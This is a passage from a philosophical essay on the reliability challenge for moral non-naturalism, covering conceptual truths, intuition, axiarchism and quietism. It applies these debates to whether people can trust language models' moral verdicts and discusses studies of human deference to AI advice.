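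A critic can ask whether evolution has also led us to mistake our strongest convictions for conceptual truths. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau reply that we recognise conceptual truths through a general ability to reason, which has proved reliable on other subjects. Natural selection probably didn't shape our opinions about which truths are conceptual, just as it didn't shape our opinions about set theory. But one of their signs of a conceptual truth is that denying it seems almost crazy, and a strong emotional aversion to cruelty could also make it seem crazy to deny that cruelty is wrong. Our general ability to reason might be less reliable on subjects that arouse such feelings than it is on set theory.

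### Whether competent people can deny the fixed points

Error theorists deny that anything is morally wrong, so they deny the fixed points. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau say error theorists therefore suffer from a "conceptual deficiency". Ingram (2015), in a reply also called *The Moral Fixed Points*, objects that error theorists and non-naturalists mean the same thing by "wrong" and disagree only about whether anything is wrong. An error theorist may begin with the intuition that torture is wrong, fail to find a believable account of what that wrongness could be, and reluctantly conclude that the intuition is mistaken. Philosophers argue the same way against free will and the reality of time, and Ingram sees nothing improper in the method.

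Cuneo and Shafer-Landau reply that a conceptual deficiency needn't involve confusion. A brilliant person may fail to acknowledge what her concepts imply because an unsound argument has persuaded her. Kyriacou (2017), in *Moral Fixed Points and Conceptual Deficiency*, adds that error theorists grasp the fixed points intuitively and resist them only when they reflect. This is plausible, but it comes close to conceding Ingram's point, since it means people competent with moral concepts can still sincerely deny the fixed points.

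In *Are the Moral Fixed Points Conceptual Truths?*, Evers and Streumer (2016) raise a more serious problem. A Christian might think that a faith must include the claim that God rewards benevolence to count as Christianity. That would not make the claim a conceptual truth, because God might not exist. At most, it is a conceptual truth that if God rewards anything, he rewards benevolence. Similarly, Evers and Streumer think our concepts guarantee at most that *if anything is wrong*, it is wrong to slaughter people for fun, which an error theorist can accept.

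The conditional version may still help a non-naturalist. She already believes that some things are wrong, and from this belief and the conditional she can infer that slaughtering people for fun is wrong. Her concept of wrongness lets her identify which acts are wrong, if any are. The difficulty is that other people could have a different concept.

Evers and Streumer imagine an "anti-moralist" with a concept of being wrong*anti*. He uses it to guide his conduct and blame, as we use our concept of wrongness, but he takes it to be a conceptual truth that it is wrong*anti* to stop people from slaughtering others for fun. If we say that he ought to use our concept, he can reply that we ought*anti* to use his. A standard non-naturalist says that some acts are wrong and none are wrong*anti*. But if non-natural facts have no effects, they did not influence which concept we acquired. The non-naturalist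 then has to explain how we came to have the concept that applies to something, which is very similar to the original challenge.

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau could say instead that an act's wrongness requires nothing in the world beyond natural facts about acts. Evers and Streumer reply that acts would then be wrong*anti* just as easily, and the view would no longer look like realism. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau leave open why we should follow morality rather than a rival code, which they call "schmorality", and say that every moral realist faces this question. They may be right that every realist faces it, but leaving it open leaves part of the reliability challenge unanswered.

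It is also debatable whether a community with very different views has a different concept. R. M. Hare imagined a missionary among cannibals who use their word for "good" to commend people who collect scalps. The missionary and the cannibals seem to disagree about who is good rather than talk about different things. Ip likewise rejects the reply from conceptual truth and defends an argument like Hare's against it. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau would have to say that people who commend slaughter either use a non-moral concept or misapply the moral one.

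### Learning moral concepts from text

If this reply works for people, much of it could work for a language model. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau don't require causal contact with wrongness, and people learn the word "wrong" largely by hearing others use it. A model's training text contains many more uses of the word than any child hears, along with the reasons people gave for applying it or refusing to.

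The reply requires an adequate understanding of the concept. If this means applying "wrong" correctly to new cases and drawing the right inferences from it, a model could learn it from text. If it also requires having felt pain or sympathy, a model that has never felt anything would lack it. Restricting the fixed points to beings like us doesn't settle whether understanding requires such feelings, because the restriction concerns whose lives the fixed points apply to, not who can understand them.

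We could test a model's grasp of conceptual truths outside ethics, where people agree on the answers. For instance, we could ask it whether two sets with the same members could be different sets, or whether a promise could be a quark (one of Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's examples). Correct answers would be evidence of a general ability to recognise conceptual truths, but they would support the model's moral verdicts only if the moral fixed points are conceptual truths too.

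People also misuse moral words. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau describe a conceptual deficiency in which someone thinks "wrong" doesn't apply to what we do to outsiders, such as people conquered in battle. A model trained mostly on books by people with this deficiency would probably learn it. One of the proposed fixed points is that it is wrong to burden people severely just because of how they look. A model that had learned this from other writers could use it to reject a good deal of racist text, but predicting text doesn't by itself teach a model which writers understood the concept properly. A model trained only on text by anti-moralists could become perfectly competent with the concept of being wrong*anti*.

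The fixed points also cover only a small part of morality. "Torturing someone for amusement is wrong" is very close to one of them, but "buying factory-farmed meat is wrong" is not. We can't learn how much a hen's suffering counts just by understanding the word "wrong". Digital minds may not be beings like us, and one with several backups resembles the people who come back to life after someone kills them. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau hope we can infer further moral truths from the fixed points and use them to correct our biases. But because the fixed points are only pro tanto, a model could know every one of them and still not know what to do when they conflict.

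### Insight into moral facts

Michael Huemer's *Ethical Intuitionism* (2005) defends the older idea that we know some moral truths by rational intuition. Lutz credits Huemer with being the first to notice, in this book, that Benacerraf's problem could extend to ethics. Huemer thinks that if something seems true to a person, she has some justification for believing it unless she has grounds for doubt. When she thinks about suffering, it seems bad to her, in roughly the way that it seems impossible for a whole to be smaller than one of its parts.

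Cutter points out in *From Moral Realism to Axiarchism* that such "intellectual seemings" can be false. For example, it may seem that a thing's volume must be the sum of the volumes of its parts, but on one common view a ball consists entirely of points, which have no volume. When a false seeming produces a belief, there is no corresponding fact to explain the belief. A true seeming presumably produces a belief in the same way, so the corresponding fact plays no part in explaining that belief either.

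In a story by Dustin Crummett, some goblins have a strong intuition that a divine Judge rewards and punishes everyone after death. They accept that the Judge has no influence on the living and that they evolved the intuition because mischievous goblins wouldn't cooperate without it. Cutter thinks it would be irrational for them to keep believing in the Judge. Huemer could agree, since the goblins now have grounds for doubt. But a non-naturalist who accepts that moral facts explain none of our intuitions seems to have similar grounds.

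Another reply is that we sometimes perceive abstract facts with the intellect. John Bengson defends this view of how we know abstract truths by intuition. On Cutter's version, when someone perceives that promises create duties, that fact is part of her perception, so it helps to explain the belief she forms. If this works for moral facts, it gives non-naturalists an account of how we grasp them that might even meet Lutz's "becausal" condition.

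It is unclear whether causally inert facts could play this role. If including the fact in the perception changes what the perception causes, then moral facts have effects. If it makes no difference, the person would have formed the same belief without perceiving anything. A defender can reply that a perfect hallucination of an apple would produce the same belief as seeing one, yet we still mention the apple when explaining the belief of someone who sees one. That is a fair point, but an apple also reflects light into people's eyes, and a causally inert fact does nothing comparable.

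Grasping moral facts might not remove the coincidence either. Cutter compares it to guessing the combination of a vault and reading the secret documents inside. The documents explain your beliefs about them, but guessing the combination would be an incredible coincidence. Suppose indignation lets people perceive the wrongness of free-riding. The wrongness then helps to explain their belief, but they were still lucky that evolution gave them feelings that match the moral facts.

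A language model could have something like Huemer's intuitions, in the limited sense that it is immediately and stably disposed to affirm that suffering is bad. But we can trace that disposition to the text and ratings it was trained on, which makes the model's position look rather like the goblins'. Intellectual perception is harder to find in a model, because its calculations would give the same verdict whether or not it perceived a moral fact. Training therefore could not favour a model that grasped moral facts over one that merely gave the same answers.

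David Chalmers thinks that special laws of nature link brain states to conscious experiences. Cutter considers whether there could also be laws that give sufficiently complex brains the power to perceive abstract facts, but thinks it would be odd for a universe without any purpose to have them. If there are such laws, similar ones might apply to computers, but we could not tell from a model's answers whether they did.

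He also suggests that moral insight might have spread among our ancestors as part of a more general capacity for reasoning that helped them survive. A developer could similarly hope that training a model to solve mathematical problems would improve its moral insight. The training might well make the model better at drawing conclusions from moral premises, but checking its proofs doesn't test whether it can identify which moral premises are true.

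### What it is to be human

Kieran Setiya thinks that a God who made us reliable would be "the only hope for ethical knowledge if the facts are constitutively independent of us", as Cutter quotes him. In *Knowing Right From Wrong* (2012), Setiya proposes that what it is to be human ties the moral facts to the human disposition to believe them, a link that doesn't need God. If he is right, it is no accident that people tend to believe moral truths.

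Lutz thinks Setiya's case against independent moral facts has a crucial flaw, since a third factor could connect such facts with our beliefs even if the facts cause nothing. But that reply doesn't help with basic moral truths.

It might be human nature to recognise that cruelty is bad, even though many people have failed to. Similarly, we accept that human beings have ten fingers, although some people have lost one. Human nature can't simply mean whatever most people think, because that would make popular prejudices true.

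The difficulty is deciding which dispositions belong to human nature. Peter van Inwagen, whom Cutter quotes, says that "typical human beings see nothing wrong with genocide", and that most people took it for granted that a tribe would kill or enslave those whose land it seized. If that attitude belongs to human nature, Setiya's link seems to make genocide permissible. We could instead call that attitude a corruption of human nature, but we would probably be relying on our own belief that genocide is wrong.

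Accepting the proposal also means giving up some of what non-naturalists want, since they hold that cruelty would be wrong whatever anyone was disposed to think. A defender can reply that creatures with a very different moral outlook wouldn't be human, so no human being could have had a duty to kill her brothers. But Darwin's hive-bee people might then have moral truths of their own, linked to what it is to be one of them. A non-naturalist who thinks they are wrong about killing their brothers could not accept this.

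A language model isn't human, so its dispositions are not part of human nature. It could be reliable only by copying people whose nature leads them towards moral truths. But a model learns from what people wrote, including what they wrote when their natural tendencies failed. If most people lost a finger, it would still be human nature to have ten, but a model trained on descriptions of people's hands would learn to expect nine. Likewise, if most writers defended slavery, the model would learn to defend it, even if those writers had all suppressed a natural tendency to see that it was wrong.

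A model may seem to have a nature of its own, fixed by its architecture and training. If the proposal allowed each kind of thinker its own moral truths, a model could then be reliable about morality for models. But that would be little help to someone who wanted to know whether she should buy factory-farmed meat. Developers could also apparently change a model's moral truths by retraining it, since retraining can change what it is disposed to say.

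### A world ordered towards the good

Cutter thinks a moral realist should consider giving up metaphysical naturalism, the view that nothing concrete exists beyond the natural world and that the natural world has no fundamental purpose. Metaphysical naturalism is distinct from naturalism about ethics, and many people who think moral facts are non-natural accept it. Cutter's alternative is axiarchism, the view that the natural world exists and has some of its basic features because it is good that it exists and has them.

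For theists, the explanation is that a perfectly good God created the world. Derek Parfit and John Leslie suggest that the world could be a certain way because that way is good, and that this could be a basic truth that doesn't depend on God. Thomas Nagel suggests that some laws of nature direct the universe towards valuable outcomes. According to Cuneo's *Dissolving the Debunker's Puzzle*, Nagel concedes that the standard evolutionary account of moral judgment is incompatible with his non-naturalism, but would rather reject that account than his moral view.

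If it is good for rational creatures to know right from wrong, an axiarchist has reason to expect that they will. A God could make this happen by setting up suitable initial conditions and laws, or by occasionally intervening to favour certain mutations, and then the match between our moral beliefs and the moral facts would not be a coincidence. Cutter adds that God perceives the moral facts directly, which connects our beliefs to them. The fact that we ought to keep our promises explains why God believes it, and God's belief explains why he gave us minds that find it obvious. A non-theist could say something similar only if the universe had something mind-like at its foundation, or if people perceived moral facts for themselves.

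Cutter also suggests that some of our innate moral feelings could be God's commands. Many people find incest wrong even in invented cases where it harms nobody, and they can't say why. If God gave them this reaction to forbid incest, the reaction would help to make incest wrong. Cutter thinks some acts would be wrong even without God's commands, such as torturing innocent people and, at least in many circumstances, disobeying a legitimate authority.

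In these explanations, moral facts influence the world. If the universe is as it is because that is good, as axiarchism holds, then goodness helps to explain what happens in it. A non-naturalist who accepts axiarchism escapes the reliability challenge largely by giving up the assumption that moral facts explain nothing about what people believe. She must also accept a controversial account of why the universe exists. Cutter admits that his argument won't persuade readers who are as sure of metaphysical naturalism as they are that torturing cats is wrong. He is writing for those who regard naturalism as no more than a respectable conjecture.

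If a perfectly good God wanted us to know right from wrong, it is surprising that people found slavery and genocide acceptable for so long. Cutter suggests that God could guide cultures as well as evolution, and mentions the argument that Christianity spread the idea of universal human rights. But Christians also defended slavery for centuries. An axiarchist can say that other goods, such as letting people work things out for themselves, explain the delay. But the more error she explains this way, the less reason her view gives us to expect reliable moral beliefs.

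If axiarchism is true, a model could benefit by learning from people whom God or Nagel's laws had guided towards the truth, though it would also inherit their errors. If some human feelings are divine commands, a model that learned to describe those feelings could report the commands, but its own dispositions would not be commands unless God had intended them to be. Nagel's laws might also favour reliable moral judgment in machines, if that is a valuable outcome, but a developer could hardly rely on this because the same laws would have been in force when slaveholders wrote their books.

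## Rejecting the demand for an explanation, and what that leaves for trusting a model

Third factors, conceptual truths and divine guidance are all attempts to explain how moral beliefs came to match the moral facts. A realist can instead reject the demand for an explanation as mistaken. If she is right, she can keep her moral beliefs without a theory of where they came from. It is less clear that rejecting the demand would help someone decide whether to rely on a language model.

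### Answering only to moral reasons

Ronald Dworkin mocked the idea that the universe contains special moral particles, which he called "morons", whose fields make acts right or wrong. He thought critics of moral realism were attacking a theory like this, and that nobody needs to hold it. In his view, someone who says that slavery is objectively wrong is making one more moral claim, for instance that slavery would be wrong even if everybody approved of it. To defend the claim, she has to give moral reasons, such as what slavery does to slaves.

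This view is a form of quietism, which holds that moral truths need no metaphysical backing and are judged only by moral standards. In Derek Parfit's version, truths about reasons have no implications for what exists. In *Being Realistic about Reasons* (2014), T. M. Scanlon thinks that each domain of thought, such as mathematics, physics or thought about reasons, has its own standards for settling what is true in it, provided its claims don't conflict with those of another domain. Claims about witches fail this test because they include claims about the causes of illness that science shows to be false. Claims about what we have reason to do include no such causal claims. Scanlon compares them to claims about sets, which mathematicians settle by reasoning, without expecting sets to cause their beliefs.

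For a quietist, "How do you know that suffering is bad?" is a request for moral reasons. Dworkin relied on a principle he took from David Hume, that no factual discovery supports a conclusion about what we ought to do unless we add a moral premise. The discovery that natural selection shaped our moral beliefs is factual, so it can't show by itself that any of them is false.

A critic can accept Hume's principle and still say that the discovery undercuts our beliefs. A quietist can reply that we should go back over the moral reasons. That is good advice for someone who learns that a pill made her believe gambling is wrong, because she can rely on her other moral beliefs, such as the belief that ruining one's family is bad. It helps less when the critic's doubt applies to all our moral beliefs.

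### Rival systems of reasons

Evers and Streumer's anti-moralist had a rival concept of wrongness. A whole community could similarly have a rival practice of discussing "counter-reasons", in which the fact that an act would cause suffering is a counter-reason in favour of doing it. Its members could argue carefully, correct one another's mistakes and say nothing that conflicts with physics. If truths about reasons require only internal standards and no conflict with other domains, there seem to be truths about counter-reasons too. We would then have a reason to rescue a drowning child and a counter-reason to let him drown. David Enoch and Tristram McPherson raised this kind of objection to Scanlon's view in 2017, arguing that it doesn't explain why we should act on reasons instead of their rivals.

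In *Morality and Mathematics* (2020), Clarke-Doane draws a more general lesson, that facts alone don't settle practical questions. On a pluralist view of mathematics like Balaguer's, someone who knows what follows from each consistent theory has no further question about which is right. If a similar pluralism were true of ethics, we could know that we ought to save the child and that, by some rival standard, we "ought" to leave him, and we would still have to decide what to do. Pluralism would make moral reliability easy to explain, but knowing the resulting truths wouldn't settle whose standards to follow.

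Scanlon answers that this is the wrong question. Someone who wonders whether to save the child wants to know what she has reason to do, and counter-reasons are irrelevant to that. If she then asks whether to follow reasons or counter-reasons, she is again asking what she has reason to do. Truths about counter-reasons needn't trouble her any more than truths about what the rules of chess permit.

This answer is convincing for someone who is making up her mind, because she has no neutral standpoint from which to compare the two systems. But a believer in counter-reasons could dismiss our reasons in the same way. Enoch can say that this believer is mistaken, since on Enoch's more demanding realism there are facts about what we have reason to do and no rival facts with the same authority. Enoch then has to explain how human beings came to believe in the right system, which is the reliability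 challenge again. A quietist can avoid having to explain this by holding that little is required for a moral claim to be true, but only by giving up the claim that reality favours our system over the other.

### Keeping the beliefs and conceding the link

A minimalist concedes that nothing links her moral beliefs with the moral facts, but defends the beliefs as safe and sensitive. She does not have to say that the critic's question is confused. In *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments* (2020), Korman and Locke object to this reply without accusing her of begging the question.

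Korman and Locke ask why it is damaging to learn that the facts had no influence on what we believe. Suppose a girl forms beliefs about who has a crush on her by consulting a magic 8-ball, a toy that gives random answers. When she realises that the answers have nothing to do with anybody's feelings, she should drop those beliefs. A minimalist thinks this is because the lack of connection shows that her beliefs could easily have been false. Korman and Locke think the lack of connection is damaging in itself.

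They support this with two cases. In the first, Martians convince Jack of their superior intellect and tell him that protons cause a certain kind of streak in a cloud chamber. The Martians know no physics. They chose the word "proton" because they like its sound, and a deep law of Martian psychology makes them like it. Protons do cause the streaks. Once Jack learns all this, he ought to give up his belief, even though he can reason that the laws of physics could not easily have been different, that the Martians could not easily have told him anything else, and that his belief is therefore safe.

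Neora has a powerful intuition that an all-powerful deity exists. She then learns that she lives in a computer simulation, whose designers gave its inhabitants this conviction because the simulation broke down without it. If there is such a deity, nothing could easily have prevented it from existing, and Neora could not easily have existed without believing in it. Judging by what she believes, then, she could not easily have been wrong, yet it seems irrational for her to go on believing.

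A defender of modal security could describe Jack's and Neora's methods so broadly that they easily lead to error, as with the gene that protects people from malaria. As in that case, describing methods that broadly would also count against our basic moral beliefs.

Korman and Locke suggest replacing the minimalist's test with the principle that a person should suspend a belief if she thinks it neither explains nor results from any facts about its subject. She can still believe that a pan of water will soon boil, because past facts about boiling water explain her belief. Korman and Locke acknowledge that this principle has difficulties too. If "the sun will set in the west" counts as a belief about the future, no fact about its subject explains it. Platonists who think numbers explain nothing would also have to suspend their mathematical beliefs, and some readers will take that as a reason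 to reject the principle.

Korman and Locke also explain why a common cause is not enough. Suppose Jack hears from a reliable source that a proton has just gone through the chamber, and infers without looking that there is a streak. The proton's passage explains both the streak and his belief. But his inference relies on what the Martians told him, so he should still suspend judgment. A third-factor explanation of moral belief has the same weakness, because it relies on a moral principle. They conclude that a realist has to find some real connection between our moral beliefs and the moral facts, not that we should give up those beliefs.

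### Whether induction would fall too

Induction is reasoning from what we have observed to what we haven't, as when we expect the berries that made us ill last year to make us ill this year. Dogramaci (2016), in *Explaining Our Moral Reliability*, argues that if the demand for an explanation discredits moral beliefs, it discredits induction as well. He begins with a requirement that many philosophers find attractive. It says that a method gives you rational beliefs only if you don't have reason, all things considered, to think that no adequate explanation of its reliability exists. A realist might then offer this explanation:

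1. Our ancestors' way of forming moral beliefs helped them survive.
2. If it helped them survive, it was reliable.
3. If theirs was reliable, so is ours.

Sharon Street and Allan Gibbard would ask what supports the second step. The obvious answer is that it led to beliefs in favour of preserving life, and that such beliefs are mostly true. But to say this is to assert most of our morality. To capture what is wrong with this answer, Dogramaci proposes the rule that an explanation is inadequate if it uses the method in question to supply premises that by themselves imply most of the beliefs the method produces. He adds an exception because logical truths follow from any premises, so the rule would otherwise automatically exclude explanations of our reliability in logic. An explanation of our reliability in vision probably passes, because although a biologist has to use her eyes to study fossils,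 nothing about fossils implies that there is a cup on her desk.

The same three steps can explain why induction is reliable, but here the third step is the weak one. Our ancestors survived partly because they correctly predicted which berries were poisonous. It doesn't follow that the same way of predicting will work for us unless we assume that nature will go on as it has. We believe that assumption only because of induction, and it implies most of our inductive conclusions, so this explanation is also inadequate by Dogramaci's rule. Since it would be absurd to give up induction, he concludes that either the requirement or the rule is false, or that the realist may take her second step for granted.

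A critic could insist that we may take the uniformity of nature for granted but not the claim that useful moral beliefs are reliable. Dogramaci concedes that the moral claim may be much less plausible on its face. He thinks a realist can accept this as long as she finds it more plausible that the claim needs no support than that moral realism is false.

The argument works against anyone who thinks circularity alone discredits moral belief. Dogramaci sets aside whether knowledge also requires an explanatory connection, and on that question the comparison is weaker. If the laws of nature are stable, the same chemistry explains why the berries poisoned our ancestors and why they will poison us. For a non-naturalist, nothing similar explains why what helped our ancestors survive would also be good.

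Elizabeth Tropman goes further and argues that one version of the demand makes sense only if moral beliefs are already credible, which is what it questions. She is responding to Gilbert Harman's idea that a supposed moral fact becomes credible by explaining why somebody holds a moral belief. In her example, Charles believes that Alice acted justly. Tropman thinks that nothing can gain credibility by explaining Charles's belief unless the belief is already credible.

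Tilley (2020), in *Moral Explanations of Moral Beliefs*, replies that Tropman has confused what Charles believes with the fact that he believes it. Charles's state of mind is a feature of the natural world, and whatever best explains it gains some credibility, even if the belief itself has none. This seems right. A doctor can treat a patient's delusion as evidence of a brain tumour without finding the delusion credible. Tilley adds that most critics say only that moral facts must explain something if we are to believe in them, not that this would be enough. Tropman's argument doesn't count against this more common version of the demand.

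### Reliability from inside moral practice

Quasi-realists, such as Simon Blackburn and Gibbard, agree with non-cognitivists that moral claims express attitudes, but try to show that we may still speak of moral truth, moral facts and moral mistakes. On their view, saying it is true that stealing is wrong just repeats the claim that stealing is wrong. They don't believe in non-natural moral facts, so they can't help a non-naturalist. But their treatment of truth is close to the quietist's, and they have worked out in more detail what someone with such a view could say about reliability.

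It might seem that they have nothing to explain, since there is nothing for an attitude to match. Sinclair and Chamberlain (2022), in *The Evolutionary Debunking of Quasi-Realism*, disagree, because having an attitude is different from endorsing it. A man may notice that he feels contempt for beggars and wish that he didn't. He can therefore ask whether the attitudes he would form after well-informed, impartial reflection would be ones he ought to have. Sinclair and Chamberlain give an explanation in three parts:

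1. Whether an act is right or wrong depends on certain non-moral features, such as the pain it causes.
2. Careful reflection generally makes us aware of those features.
3. When we are aware of them, we generally respond with appropriate moral beliefs.

Sinclair and Chamberlain compare this to the third-factor replies that realists give. Like those replies, it depends on a moral claim, in this case about which features matter. They accept that any part of it could turn out to be false. For example, armchair reflection might hide what poverty is like, or we might discover that other features matter. They count this fallibility as an advantage over constructivism, which guarantees that one way of forming moral beliefs is reliable.

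Darwin's hive-bee people could give the same explanation with their own list of features. A quasi-realist would answer that their list is wrong, and would mean this as a moral criticism. She can reasonably stop there, because she never claimed that our beliefs match facts independent of all moral practice. A non-naturalist does claim this, so if she uses the explanation, she still has to say why our list matches those facts and theirs doesn't.

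### Why relying on a model is different

If you ask a woman whether cruelty is wrong, she will think about cruelty. She can't set aside her whole moral outlook and choose another, so she has some excuse for reasoning from inside it. But she can choose whether to rely on a model. Its verdicts are facts about a machine, like thermometer readings, and she needs some reason to think they track the truth.

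The parity argument gives her no such reason, because people don't need a chatbot to think about right and wrong the way they need induction to live. Minimalism doesn't help much either, since it only tells people when they may keep the moral beliefs they already have. Sinclair and Chamberlain's explanation is more useful because it suggests a test like Vandenburgh's. If she thinks a farm's methods are wrong because they cause pain, she can describe the same farm with animals that feel nothing and see whether the model's verdict changes. This would show whether the model responds to the features she thinks are important, but it couldn't show that she is right about them.

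Quietism holds that our moral judgments are acceptable as they stand, so it allows a person to check a model's verdicts against her own. Where the two agree, she learns that the model shares her view, but the cases where they differ are more interesting.

Suppose Maya buys food for a school canteen and is 80% sure that buying factory-farmed meat is not wrong. A model tells her that it is. She has previously tested the model on 100 moral questions about which she felt certain, and it agreed with her on 90. Let *r* be the chance that the model is right about this kind of question. If its errors are independent of hers, the probability that it is right in this case is:

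0.2*r* / (0.2*r* + 0.8(1 − *r*))

If *r* is 0.9, as in her test, the result is 69%, and Maya should change her mind. If *r* is 0.5, the result is 20%, and the model's verdict gives her no reason to revise her opinion. She should think the model is probably right and she is wrong only if it is right more than 80% of the time on such questions.

Maya can't tell from her test which figure to use. She picked questions she was certain about, and human writing is nearly unanimous on most of them, so a model that copies people will do well. But people disagree about factory farming. Agreeing with her is also not the same as being accurate.

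A quietist might point out that we trust pocket calculators even though numbers have no effect on them. We check a calculator on sums we can do ourselves and then accept its answers to sums we can't. But its success on easy sums is evidence about hard ones because we also know that it applies the same rules of addition to both. We have no agreed rule for getting from "torturing someone for amusement is wrong" to a verdict on Maya's chicken. On the quietist view, Maya needs no outside support for her own moral judgments, but that gives her no reason to trust the model when it departs from them.

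### Two models and one dismissal

Suppose a second company's model, which also agreed with Maya on 90 of her 100 questions, tells her that buying factory-farmed meat is fine. She asks each company why she should believe its model.

The first company says that hens suffer terribly in crowded sheds and that a cheaper lunch doesn't justify this, so its model's verdict is true. The second says that feeding children well on a small budget matters more than the comfort of hens, so its model's verdict is true. When Maya asks what connects either model with the moral facts, both companies tell her that she is confused. They say that only moral reasons bear on a moral question, and that they have already given her their moral reasons.

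If quietism is correct, neither company has made a philosophical mistake by dismissing the demand for an explanation. But one of them has made a moral mistake, and Maya can't use the dismissal to find out which, because both companies make it. The models' verdicts don't help her either. If the models are equally reliable and err independently, one verdict multiplies the odds that buying the meat is wrong by *r*/(1 − *r*) and the other multiplies them by (1 − *r*)/*r*. These cancel out, leaving Maya 80% sure, as she was before. If pluralism is true, both models might be right about their own systems of reasons, but she would still have to decide what to order.

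But she can think about what the companies said. If she didn't know how crowded the sheds were, the first company's argument may change her mind. Her new opinion would rest on her own judgment that this much suffering outweighs the saving, and the argument would be just as good if she had read it on a leaflet. A model can improve someone's moral views this way even if nobody has shown that its verdicts are reliable, as long as the person weighs its reasons herself.

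### How people treat a model's advice

People don't seem to use moral advice from models in this way. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three experiments in Britain on everyday conflicts between selfish and generous choices. In one such conflict, a man has promised to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200, then discovers that he could get $300 online. In the first experiment, 189 participants read advice written by GPT-4o, which some believed came from a philosopher with a doctorate. Participants leaned towards whatever the advice recommended, and it made no detectable difference whether they thought a person or a machine had written it, although they rated the philosopher as more reliable.

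In the second experiment, 490 people gave their opinion on a dilemma, chatted with a model called AdviceAI, and then saw its advice on that dilemma. For half of them, the researchers had instructed the model to be useless in the chat. It advised someone with lazy teammates to try daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. These participants rated its advice as very poor. A poor record should make someone cautious about an instrument, but Landes and colleagues found no sign that the model's later, sensible-looking advice on the dilemma persuaded these participants less than it persuaded those who had seen it perform well.

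In the third experiment, 663 participants saw the same selfish recommendation with plausible reasons, with absurd reasons, or with only a neutral summary of the dilemma. Without reasons, the recommendation moved opinions 6.9 points towards the selfish option on a 100-point scale, and plausible reasons didn't move them significantly further. The absurd reasons, which included laptops becoming sentient and fortune-telling squirrels, moved opinions 6.9 points the other way. Landes and colleagues hadn't predicted this reversal and advise caution about it. Participants largely said that the advice hadn't affected their answer.

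Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a model's recommendation if nothing about it looks obviously wrong. They also report a similar result from Krügel and colleagues in 2026, who found that adding a short justification did not make ChatGPT's advice on a dilemma about sacrificing someone more persuasive. However, the shifts were modest, and in the laptop case, participants given "no reasons" may still have had the most important one, because the main reason for selling online is the extra $100 and the neutral summary already mentioned both prices. Still, if people respond to real chatbots the same way, many users would be treating models as reliable guides to moral questions without having checked that they are.

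### Assessing reasons instead of verdicts

Researchers who test models have mostly focused on verdicts too. *Beyond Verdicts*, a 2026 conference paper by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, reviewed 69 studies of models' moral competence published between 2020 and 2025. All but one examined verdicts, and 52 compared models' answers with a reference standard such as the opinions of crowd workers. Only 27 assessed the quality of the models' reasoning.

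Snoswell and colleagues think that, outside extreme cases, researchers should stop trying to score models against a correct answer, because reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral questions. Following John Rawls, they propose asking whether a model is reasonable. A reasonable model would avoid clearly unacceptable verdicts, give adequate reasons for its verdicts, treat morally similar cases alike, and make only understandable mistakes. They also want harder tests, because nearly all the studies gave models descriptions that had already picked out the morally important facts, which they compare to doing 99% of the work for the models. A better test would give a model a long, messy record of events and check whether it noticed that anything was morally at stake, or asked for information it lacked.

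The proposal suits quietism well, since we can judge reasons and consistency by our own moral standards without first explaining how anyone is reliable. But it has the same limit, because someone has to decide which verdicts are unacceptable and which reasons are adequate, and a panel of slaveholders would have decided wrongly. Both models Maya consulted might pass. Snoswell and colleagues would not regard that as a failure, because they want people and machines with different views to be able to cooperate. A non-naturalist who accepts that goal still has to say that one of the two models is wrong about the meat.

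None of the 69 studies tested whether the reasons a model gave were the ones that produced its verdict. This matters little if Maya weighs the reasons herself, because an argument can be good even if the model came up with it after reaching its verdict. But if the school lets a model do the ordering, the gap matters a great deal, because she would be relying on the model's stated concern for hens to predict what it will buy next month. If that concern played no part in its verdict, she can't use it to predict the next order.
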